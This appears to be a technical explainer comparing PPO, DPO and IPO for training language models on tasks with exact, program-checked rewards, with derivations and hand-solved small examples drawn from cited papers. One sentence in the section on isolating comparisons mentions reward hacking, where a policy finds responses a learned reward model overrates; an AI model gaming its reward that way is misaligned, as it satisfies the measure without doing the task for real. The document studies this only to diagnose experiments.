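# PPO, DPO and IPO compared on controlled tasks with exact rewards

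## The three methods and what an exact reward changes

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are three ways of training a language model to give better answers more often. Each starts from a model that can already answer questions in a sensible format, and each needs a signal of which answers are better. In PPO, the model writes new answers throughout training and receives a score for each. DPO and IPO instead train the model on a stored collection of answer pairs, with the better answer in each pair marked.

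Much of the work on these methods concerns chat and summarisation, where quality depends on what readers like and nobody can compute the true score. Other experiments use tasks that a program can check, such as number puzzles, code with unit tests, or mathematics problems with a known result. The score is then exact, so a faulty judge cannot be the cause of a bad result. Such tasks also matter in practice. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists reinforcement learning on "verifiable rewards" as one of the three main kinds of training after pretraining, along with imitating example answers and tuning on preferences.

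### The training problem

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in a response y is the model's probability of giving that response to the prompt x. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, π(y|x). Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy, and they use the same word for the model being trained.

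Training usually begins after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference model, π₀. With r(x,y) as the reward for response y to prompt x, the aim is to

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when policy and reference agree, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient β sets the price of that drift. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one leaves it free to chase reward.

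*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) mostly uses β = 0.05 in its PPO runs. At that setting, the penalty subtracts one point of reward from a response that has become e²⁰ times (nearly 500 million times) as likely as it was under the reference. In a response of 200 tokens, the probability of each token has to rise by only about a tenth to produce that change.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing drift. The penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which a learned reward is accurate, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. An exact reward removes only the first reason, because a correct checking program is as accurate on strange responses as on familiar ones. With an exact reward, an experimenter can therefore often use a smaller β, and a value that suited a chat model is a poor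 guide to the right value for a puzzle.

### PPO step by step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). When PPO is used to train a language model, each round of training has four steps.

**Sample.** The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.

A reward model or a checking program gives each finished response a score, which the trainer adds at the last token only. The KL penalty applies to every token and equals −β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that token and the reference's. In a worked example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), the end-of-text token has a score of 4.5, and the other rewards are per-token penalties.

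**Estimate the advantage.** A raw score is hard to learn from, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value network or critic, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token measures how much better things went than this prediction. With V(t) for the prediction just before token t and r(t) for the reward at that token, the one-step surprise is

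δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t),

and the advantage is δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …, for some λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the predictions in the middle cancel, leaving the reward that actually followed minus the prediction at t. At λ = 0 the estimate rests almost wholly on the value network. Small values of λ give steadier estimates, at the cost of building the value network's mistakes into the update.

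**Update, with a clip.** Let ρ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A ),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the ends of the interval and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token with probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further brings nothing more. If the advantage is negative, the gain from lowering the probability stops at 0.08. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: a change in the wrong direction still counts at its full cost. The trainer can then make several passes over the same batch before discarding it and sampling again.

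The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. The clip limits movement from the policy that generated the current samples, while the KL penalty limits movement from the reference model throughout training.

How much the clip matters depends on the setting. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty. But on language models, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that the clip took effect less than 5% of the time, and that training went about as well without it. In their runs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, reward also rose steadily with λ and was highest at λ = 1, where the value network has the least influence. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates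 its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the excessively large updates that PPO is designed to prevent rarely arise. When PPO fails on a language task, the clip is therefore probably not the first thing to check.

PPO can require four networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the value network and the reward model. A checking program replaces the reward model, which saves memory. However, both *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and *The N+ Implementation Details* initialize the value network as a copy of the reward model, and the latter credits this with better early updates. With an exact reward there may be no reward model to copy, so the value network has to start from the SFT model or the base model with a new output layer.

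Many later experiments do not use a value network. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. In RLOO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then applies PPO's clipped update. If one of four responses is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, RLOO gives advantages of 1 and −⅓, and GRPO gives about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero under both methods, so the prompt provides no training signal about the task in that round.

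Ahmadian and colleagues report that RLOO beat both PPO and DPO on all their datasets and models. The tasks were dialogue and summarisation with learned rewards, so the result does not show how the methods compare when the reward is exact.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry assumption

When no program can score a response, someone has to build a substitute. People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one, so the raw material is usually a set of preference pairs: a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. To turn comparisons into scores, researchers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ is

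P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is a network that learns these hidden scores. The usual construction, as Lambert describes it, takes a language model and adds a small output layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and returns one number. Training minimises

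−log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

over the pairs, which is the same as making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Trainers commonly go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Only differences enter the loss, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A reward-model score of 4.5 has no meaning by itself, whereas an exact reward of 1 can mean that the answer is right.

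The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single score underlies all the comparisons and that judges err at a rate that depends on the gap between the two responses' scores. Human raters can violate the first assumption, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An exact reward guarantees it, since a program computes the score. But the second assumption fails when a program labels the pairs, because the better response wins every time, however small the gap.

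### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that the penalised objective has a solution that one can write down. Fix a prompt and put the KL term inside the average. The quantity to maximise is the average, over responses from π, of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Dividing by β and changing the sign turns this into a minimisation of the average of

log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β.

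Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

log( π(y|x) / [π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it. The average then becomes the KL divergence between π and the normalised distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

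π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Nobody can use it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 128,000-token vocabulary for Llama 3, which allows about 10⁵¹ responses of just ten tokens.

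Rafailov and colleagues got round the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. Subtract one reward from the other and the term disappears. What remains is the margin, the amount by which the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one more than the reference model does:

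m = log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ).

Putting βm in place of the reward gap in the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(βm).

So DPO trains the language model as a reward model, with β log(π/π₀) as the implicit reward. Training needs only the log-probabilities of the two stored responses under π and π₀, without any sampling.

Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight proportional to σ(−βm). This factor is one half at the start, when the policy and reference are identical. It approaches 1 on pairs that the policy orders badly wrong and shrinks towards 0 on pairs it already separates well. It never reaches 0, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, both probabilities can fall during training as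 long as the rejected one falls faster, as Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. This is a serious problem on a task with a checkable answer, because the chosen response may be the correct one and the model could become less likely to produce it while the loss improves.

### IPO and its fixed target

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO because they thought DPO kept the policy close to the reference model less strongly than it appeared to. They start from a general objective, which is to maximise the average of Ψ(p), minus β times the KL divergence. Here p is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to one from the distribution that produced the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), this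 objective has the same best policy as DPO and as reward-model training followed by reinforcement learning.

The log-odds cause the problem. They rise by 1 when a preference goes from 50% to 73%, and also when it goes from 99% to about 99.6%. At 100% they are infinite, so the incentive is infinite too and no finite β can balance it. Small datasets often record a preference of 100% even when readers are unsure. If readers prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent readers will all choose it in about half of all cases.

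Azar and colleagues suggest that the older method was less affected by this because its separate reward model underfits in practice. Regularisation keeps the reward model's scores finite even where infinite scores would fit the data best, and this also restrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that accidental protection.

IPO replaces the log-odds with p itself, which cannot exceed 1. The best policy has the same exponential form as before, with the reward of a response now equal to its win rate against the data distribution. The loss for one pair is

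( m − 1/(2β) )²,

with m the same margin as in DPO. (Azar and colleagues write τ for β.) The factor of two arises because each stored pair counts in both orders. Read as "y⁺ beat y⁻", it sets a target of 1/β for the margin. In the reverse order it sets a target of 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between, at 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one should be e⁵, or about 148, times what they are under the reference. A margin beyond the target raises the loss, and training pulls it back.

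The practical difference is that DPO's loss, unlike IPO's, has no finite lowest point on pairs with error-free labels. The original evidence for IPO was modest. Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial problems with at most four possible responses and left language models to future work.

### What each method receives when the reward is exact

Suppose a program scores answers by the share of tests they pass, and three answers to one prompt score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. PPO uses these scores directly, so moving from 0.9 to 1.0 increases the advantage a little, and moving from 0.1 to 1.0 increases it a lot. DPO and IPO use only which answer in a pair scored higher, so the pairs (1.0, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.1) get the same label. DPO initially gives both pairs equal weight, and IPO gives them the same target. Lambert counts this equal treatment among DPO's weaknesses, and several later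 variants try to correct it.

Noisy human labels can preserve some information about the size of a score gap that exact labels discard. If raters followed the Bradley-Terry model, with these test scores as the hidden scores, the better answer would win about 52% of comparisons in the close pair and 71% in the lopsided one. Enough repeated comparisons would reveal the sizes of the gaps. A program that always picks the higher score produces 100% in both, so its error-free labels carry less information about the gaps. A reward model trained on these labels has the same limitation, since it also learns only from the order.

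With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, every usable pair has the same reward gap, so reducing the rewards to preferences loses no information about the gap's size. But pairs of two wrong answers or two right ones have no winner and are dropped. If every stored answer to a hard problem is wrong, DPO and IPO learn nothing from that problem. PPO might still find a correct answer later in training, as the policy improves.

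Where the responses come from matters as much as how they are labeled. PPO scores responses sampled from the current policy, so a new kind of mistake gets a low score soon after it appears. DPO and IPO in their standard offline form score only the responses in the dataset, so the loss has no term for a response outside it, even if training makes that response more likely. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy, assuming that the data distribution and the reference model cover the same responses. They show that without this condition, infinitely many policies can fit the data equally well.

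The same β also has a different effect in each method. If a correct answer has reward 1 and an incorrect one has reward 0, the closed-form solution gives PPO a target margin of 1/β between them. IPO's target is half that, and DPO has no finite target. At β = 0.1, PPO's target is 10 and IPO's is 5. A fair experiment therefore tries a range of β values for each method instead of giving all three the same one.

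### Best-of-n and pass@k

Best-of-n and pass@k help to show whether training has achieved anything that plain sampling could not. Best-of-n draws n responses from the policy without training it, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It takes a lot of compute each time it is used, but it separates the quality of the reward from the difficulty of optimising it. For that reason Rafailov and colleagues included it as a baseline, with up to 128 samples per prompt in their dialogue test. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 65%.

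When the reward is exact and takes only the values 0 and 1, best-of-n accuracy equals pass@n, because the checker finds a correct answer whenever the sample contains one. With a learned reward, best-of-n accuracy can fall below pass@n, because the reward model may score a wrong answer above a right one. This gap directly measures the reward model's errors before any policy training. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 means that the policy can already produce correct answers and that training mainly has to make them more frequent.

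### Which comparison isolates what

A checking program can both score fresh samples during training and label stored pairs in advance. PPO, DPO and IPO can therefore be run on the same task from the same starting model, and the program can measure the final accuracy of each.

| Run | Training signal | Responses used to train the policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, exact reward | A number from the program | Fresh samples from the policy |
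| PPO, learned reward | A number from a reward model trained on the program's labels | Fresh samples from the policy |
| DPO or IPO | The program's labels | Stored pairs |

The two PPO runs use the same optimiser and sampling method but get their rewards from different sources. If PPO masters the task with the exact reward and fails with the learned one, the likely cause is the reward model. It may rank responses wrongly, or the policy may have found responses that the reward model overrates, which is reward hacking. If both runs fail, the cause is more likely to be PPO's settings, its value network, or a shortage of correct samples to learn from. The comparison is imperfect because the reward model learned from labels that don't record the sizes of the reward gaps, and the value network may have started differently in each run.

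PPO with a learned reward and DPO start from the same labelled pairs, so comparing them tests two ways of turning labels into a policy. PPO fits a reward and then trains the policy on samples scored by that reward, while DPO fits the policy directly. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy, even when judges do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some finite reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. This condition fails when the labels are never wrong. When it holds, any gap between the methods must come from practical limits such as finite data and early stopping, so it has to be measured by experiment. PPO may also have more to train on, because it can use prompts that have no labelled pairs. Rafailov and colleagues note that their PPO runs on summaries used such prompts and their DPO runs did not.

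The comparison between PPO with the exact reward and DPO or IPO is the simplest to run and the easiest to over-interpret. It shows whether someone who has a checking program should train against it directly or use it once to label a dataset. It doesn't show why one option works better, because the signal, the source of the responses and the algorithm all change together. It helps to add a run in which the current policy writes new pairs during training, the program labels them, and the policy is trained on them with the DPO loss. If this online version catches up with PPO, the problem was the stored data rather than the loss.

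Rafailov and colleagues used a version of this design when they introduced DPO. They defined a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward for continuations of film reviews and used it to label pairs of continuations. They then compared DPO with two versions of PPO, one trained on the classifier's score and the other on a reward learned from the pairs. The classifier is itself a trained network, so its score was an exact reward only by definition, but every run could be measured against it.

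Ordinary chat benchmarks have no exact reward. If PPO loses to DPO on one of them, the reward model may not match people's preferences, PPO may have failed to raise the reward it was given, or the judge may favor the style of DPO's answers. All three produce the same result. Training PPO on the true reward would tell them apart, but that reward isn't available.

Changing the judge's instructions can reverse the ranking of two methods. For their summarisation test, Rafailov and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries with PPO's, keeping the models and their settings the same each time. DPO won 47% of the comparisons when the instructions asked only which summary better captured the important points, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of comparisons.

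## Problems with two or three responses, solved by hand

When a prompt has only two or three possible responses, we can derive the best policy under each method exactly with a few lines of algebra, though language models face far larger problems. A bad result must then come from the loss, the labels, the choice of pairs, or a policy too restricted to express the right answer, rather than from an unlucky sample or a poor learning rate.

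### Two responses and labels that never err

Suppose a program scores one response 1.0 and the other 0.1, and the reference model produces each half the time. At the optimum of PPO's penalised objective, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), so the better response has probability σ(0.9/β).

DPO and IPO need preference labels. For this pair, the better response wins 71% of the time when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and every time when a program assigns them. The table gives the best policy's probability for the better response in each case.

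| Method | How often the better response wins | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised RL | (uses the scores) | 0.711 | 0.9999 |
| DPO | 71% | 0.711 | 0.9999 |
| DPO | always | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |
| IPO | 71% | 0.553 | 0.892 |
| IPO | always | 0.622 | 0.993 |

With noisy labels, DPO agrees exactly with reinforcement learning. Its average loss is lowest where σ(βm) equals the observed win rate of 0.711, which gives βm = 0.9. With exact labels, the condition becomes σ(βm) = 1, which no finite margin m satisfies. At β = 1,000, reinforcement learning would give each response a probability of almost exactly one half, but DPO's optimum would still give the preferred response a probability of 1.

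In practice training stops at some point, so β still affects a DPO run with exact labels by changing the speed of training. If gradient descent acts directly on the margin with a small learning rate, the time needed to reach margin m is proportional to (e^(βm) − 1 + βm)/β². At β = 1, raising the better response's probability from 0.5 to 0.9999 takes about 98 times as long as raising it to 0.99. At β = 0.1 it takes only 2.3 times as long. The number of steps therefore limits how far the policy moves from the reference, which the penalty was meant to do.

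The table also shows that the same β has different effects in reinforcement learning and IPO. At β = 0.1, reinforcement learning gives the worse response a probability of about 1 in 8,000, while IPO gives it about 1 in 150. To match reinforcement learning here, IPO needs a β 1.8 times smaller. But if the scores were 1.0 and 0.9, reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 would give the better response a probability of only 0.731, while IPO would still give it 0.993 because the label would be the same. IPO would then need a β five times larger to match. Because there is no fixed conversion between the β values of the two methods, the puzzle experiments described later rely on a sweep over β.

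DPO's extreme answer, which puts all the probability on the better response, is correct if the score is right and nothing else matters. It is a problem for near-ties, because DPO treats a response that scores 0.99 the same as one that scores 0.1. In networks, widening the margin on one prompt can also disturb others.

### Three responses with a strict order

Azar and colleagues checked the argument by training on three responses, a, b and c, with one adjustable number per response. Each run took 18,000 steps of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, and they repeated it with ten random seeds. The dataset contained each pair once, with a preferred to b, b to c, and a to c. DPO put all its probability on a at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large.

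IPO's target margin is 1/(2β) for each of the three pairs, but it cannot meet all three targets because the margin of a over c is the sum of the other two. It should therefore settle at the least-squares solution, where the margin is 1/(3β) for a over b and for b over c, and 2/(3β) for a over c. The probabilities of a, b and c are then 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

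Comparing each of three pairs once can also produce a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. By symmetry, both methods would then stay at the uniform reference. A program that scores responses cannot produce a cycle. Unless two scores tie, its exact labels always give the strict order, the case in which DPO ignores the reference.

Azar and colleagues also report the opposite case, in which DPO removes any response that never wins. This run is harder to interpret because the dataset printed for it contains only comparisons between a and b, one in each order, so neither loss has a term for c. The result presumably comes from data in which c lost at least once. The reasoning holds in that case, and it matters for exact rewards because the lowest-scoring response to a prompt never wins a comparison. DPO treats a response that appears once and loses narrowly the same as one that loses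 badly a hundred times.

### A response that the data leave out

In the examples so far, the data covered every response. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, removed one. Their example has three responses. The reference gives the first two probability 0.5 each and the third probability 0, and the dataset holds a single pair, in which the first beats the second. If the policy gives the first response probability a and the second probability b, the DPO loss is

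log(1 + (b/a)^β).

The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second response's probability b is 0, whatever the first response's probability a is. A policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore fits the data perfectly, although nobody judged the third response. PPO's best policy cannot give the third response any probability, because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the third response's reference probability is zero.

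The example completes the proof of the theorem that the policies obtained by fitting a reward model to a dataset and then maximising the penalised reward are a strict subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss on the same data. They are a subset because a policy that is optimal for a learned reward has that reward as its implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. It therefore achieves the same DPO loss as the reward model achieved in training.

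The proof, however, assumes that both kinds of training minimise their losses exactly, and that the reward model and the policy can represent any function. The word "strictly" also depends on the reference policy giving a response zero probability. A language model gives every response some probability, however small, and in that case the converse holds too. If a policy π minimises the DPO loss, then the reward β log(π/π₀) fits the labels equally well, and π is the best policy for that reward. The two sets are then the same, in line with the equivalence that Azar and colleagues proved.

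So the theorem gives no general reason to think PPO with a learned reward is safer. Suppose the reference probabilities are instead 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and a reward model scores the first response 1 and the third, which it never saw, 2. At β = 0.1, the best policy for that reward puts 99.8% on the third response. If the third response's true score is 0 and a program gives PPO that score, the best policy puts less than one in a million on it. This protection comes from the exact score, which the theorem does not cover because it concerns rewards learned from the data.

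The policies that minimise a loss also differ from the ones that training finds. If each response has its own parameter, as in Azar's bandits, a comparison of the first two responses gives no gradient for the third parameter. Training then raises the first parameter and lowers the second, which reduces the third response's probability. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) make this objection in *Sail into the Headwind* to a related argument about DPO, in which parameters had to change without any samples to change them.

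A neural network shares its parameters between responses, so an update for one pair can change the probabilities of others. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts and eight responses. The policy and the reward model were small networks, each prompt had one correct response, and a random dataset covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of some responses missing from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but PPO, trained on that reward, kept their probability low and found the correct responses. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO applies to the responses it samples, whether or not the dataset contains them.

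This is better evidence than the three-response example because an ordinary training procedure produced the fault, but it is still limited. Xu and colleagues do not report averages over repeated runs or results for a range of β, and PPO's success depended on how large the reward model's errors happened to be. They also do not report a run of PPO on the true reward, which would have shown how much of PPO's remaining error came from the reward model.

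IPO also leaves the probability of an omitted response undetermined. With a uniform reference, β = 0.1 and one pair that omits the third response, the IPO loss is minimized whenever the first response is about 148 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.918, 0.006 and 0.075 meet this condition, and so do 0.0993, 0.0007 and 0.9. Training with one number per response reaches the first set, although both sets have the same loss.

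### A policy with too few parameters

Even with full coverage, DPO can make the policy worse than it was at the start. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of this in which the data include every pair and the reference covers every response equally.

Three responses have rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for the responses are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely relative to the second, and lowering it does the opposite. Both have higher rewards than the third response, but no value of θ makes them both more likely than the third.

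At the starting point, a small increase h in θ adds h/3 to the first response's probability, takes h/3 from the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. The average reward changes by (1 − 2)h/3, or −h/3, so PPO with the exact reward should lower θ. With the KL penalty at β = 1, the best θ is about −1.0, which gives an average reward of 1.42.

DPO and IPO receive pairs, and the answer depends on how many of each kind there are. Gopalan and colleagues first used 5 comparisons of the first response with the second, 5 of the second with the third, and 50 of the first with the third. Then they used 10 of each. Their figures agree with a hand calculation at β = 1 in which the labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities. With labels that never err, IPO is easy to solve as well. The reference is uniform, so the margins of the winner over the loser are −2θ, −θ and θ for the three kinds of pair. Writing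 c for the target 1/(2β), the total loss for the uneven counts is

5(−2θ − c)² + 5(−θ − c)² + 50(θ − c)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 75θ = 35c, so θ = 7c/15. With equal counts, the condition becomes 6θ = −2c, so θ = −c/3. The same three kinds of pair, all labeled correctly, can therefore move the policy in either direction, depending on how often each kind appears.

| Training signal, at β = 1 | θ, uneven counts | Average reward | θ, equal counts | Average reward |
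|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Bradley–Terry labels (Gopalan and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.895 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO, Bradley–Terry labels (Gopalan and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.969 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| DPO, exact labels (by hand) | 1.08 | 0.85 | −0.76 | 1.31 |
| IPO, exact labels (by hand) | 0.23 | 0.93 | −0.17 | 1.06 |
| KL-regularised RL, exact reward (by hand) | −1.0 | 1.42 | −1.0 | 1.42 |

With the uneven counts, DPO and IPO both make the best response, the second, the least likely of the three. Most of the comparisons correctly rank the first response above the third, and this policy can fit them only by raising θ, which makes the second response less likely. With exact labels, the sign of θ flips under both methods when comparisons of the first with the third outnumber those of the second with the third plus twice those of the first with the second. If the latter two pairs are compared 5 times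 each, the threshold is 15.

Cleaner labels increase DPO's error here from 0.40 to 1.08. The DPO loss still has its minimum at a finite θ, although the two-response case might suggest that θ would go to infinity, because the three pairs constrain one parameter in conflicting ways. The loss therefore lacks a minimum only when the policy is flexible enough to satisfy every label at once.

IPO looks better than DPO in the uneven case and worse in the even one, both because it changes the policy less at β = 1. At β = 0.1, IPO with exact labels reaches θ = 2.33 on the uneven data and gives the best response a probability of less than 1%.

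Gopalan and colleagues explain the result as a projection. DPO looks for the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the policy can represent, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can represent the true reward, the weights do not matter, because the closest match is perfect. Otherwise, the weights determine which errors remain. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the same issue statistically, in terms of how closely the policy's scores can approximate the true log-odds of each preference. It also notes that DPO ranks responses by the ratio of their probability under the policy to their probability under the reference, not by raw probability. A policy can therefore rank a pair correctly by DPO's measure and still produce the worse response more often.

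The example shows that the failure can happen, but not how often, and it is uncertain how far the result carries over to language models. The policy in the example has one parameter. A language model can have billions, but that is still far fewer than the number of possible responses, and some fine-tuning methods train only a small part of the network.

### How the choice of pairs moves the optimum

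Ordinary sampling can produce these uneven counts. If someone draws two responses independently for each comparison, the ratio 5 : 5 : 50 arises when the best response turns up once in 21 draws and the other two share the rest equally. A hard problem, on which the starting model rarely produces the best answer, would give data like this.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) works out how sampling affects a policy with one free number per response. IPO's best policy weights each reference probability by e^(w/β), where w is the response's average win rate against responses drawn from the sampling distribution. (The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here.) Because w depends on which responses are sampled, changing the sampling distribution changes the optimum even if every label stays the same.

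With exact labels and two responses, the difference in win rates is always one half, so sampling has no effect. With three responses, the margin between neighbours in the ranking is half their combined share of the samples, divided by β. At β = 0.1, if the top two responses each make up 5% of the samples, the margin between them is 0.5, and IPO gives them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. If they each make up 45%, the margin is 4.5, and the probabilities are 0.988 and 0.011. Reinforcement learning on the scores would give the same answer in both cases, because the scores are the same.

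The order of the responses stays the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds whenever preferences are "strongly transitive", meaning that a response beats one further down the ranking at least as reliably as it beats a closer one. Labels from an exact score and Bradley–Terry preferences both satisfy this condition. Without it, no fixed way of sampling guarantees that IPO ranks first the response that beats all others. With exact rewards, sampling therefore affects how strongly IPO separates the responses but not their order. Chen and colleagues find that sampling better responses more often widens the gaps near the top of the ranking, so a dataset drawn from a stronger model can produce a sharper policy at the same β.

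For DPO, the effect of sampling depends on the kind of label. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy is flexible, the optimum is the same under any sampling that covers every response, because a single set of margins matches all the win rates. With exact labels there is no finite optimum, and sampling affects only how fast each margin grows. Chen and colleagues show that outside the Bradley–Terry case, DPO depends on sampling in a way similar to what they found for IPO.

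IPO can also be run in rounds, with each round's policy supplying the next round's samples and becoming its reference. If preferences are strongly transitive and no two responses are equally good, the policy ends up with all its probability on the top response. That is the goal on a puzzle with one right answer, but the process also removes responses that are only slightly worse than the top one, however large β is.

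### Pessimistic repairs

Because the exact scores are available, one remedy is to replace the label "always wins" with the win probability under the Bradley–Terry model, which is 0.711 for scores of 1.0 and 0.1. The two orders of the pair are then weighted by 0.711 and 0.289. With these weights, DPO's loss is lowest at βm = 0.9, the same answer that reinforcement learning gives. This restores only the information lost when the scores were converted to labels, and it does not address responses that are missing from the data.

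Most recent proposals are for people who do not have the scores. They make training pessimistic, which means assuming the worst wherever the data leave room for doubt. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a separate set of labelled pairs to judge how far to trust an inferred preference. Where the preference looks clear, they add a penalty of εβm to the DPO loss when βm is positive. If ε is less than one half, the loss is then lowest when the policy's implied win rate, σ(βm), equals 1 − ε, which is 90% for ε = 0.1.

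This gives DPO a finite optimum even when all the labels agree. On the two-response problem, though, it would match reinforcement learning only at ε = 0.289, and a different pair of scores would need a different value. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the calibration set and the chosen confidence levels stay fixed, pessimism can keep the policy short of the best one on some problems, however many more prompts and responses it trains on. When the labels come from a reliable program, the method risks this error to guard against mistakes that the labels do not contain.

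Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, deal with poorly covered responses instead. They split the data into separate parts, train a DPO-style policy on each, adjust the policies to a common scale, and give each response the lowest score it gets from any of them, so a response that looks good in only one part of the data gains little. For finite sets of prompts and responses with a free parameter for each, they prove that the method competes with any policy whose responses the data cover well. Standard DPO has no such guarantee unless the data cover every policy that training could produce.

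A third approach changes the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) studies a form of DPO that also uses ratings, and one version adds a χ² divergence to the KL term. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, while the χ² divergence grows with the ratio itself. If a policy raises a response's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the KL divergence is about 3.8 and the χ², in the paper's scaling, is about 40. The added term therefore heavily penalizes policies that put their weight on responses the reference hardly ever gives, and the resulting guarantee again requires good coverage of only one good policy.

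A stronger penalty is not always enough when labels contain errors. Rashidinejad and Tian give an example with three responses in which the data cover the best one well and a poor one hardly at all. If the poor response wins its only comparison by luck, DPO and IPO learn to favour it, and so does a version of DPO with a χ² penalty for values of β up to ⅓. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward exceeds 0.15 with at least 10% probability, however many samples the dataset has. In a second example, the starting policy is already the best available, and training makes it worse if a rare but good response loses one comparison by bad luck.

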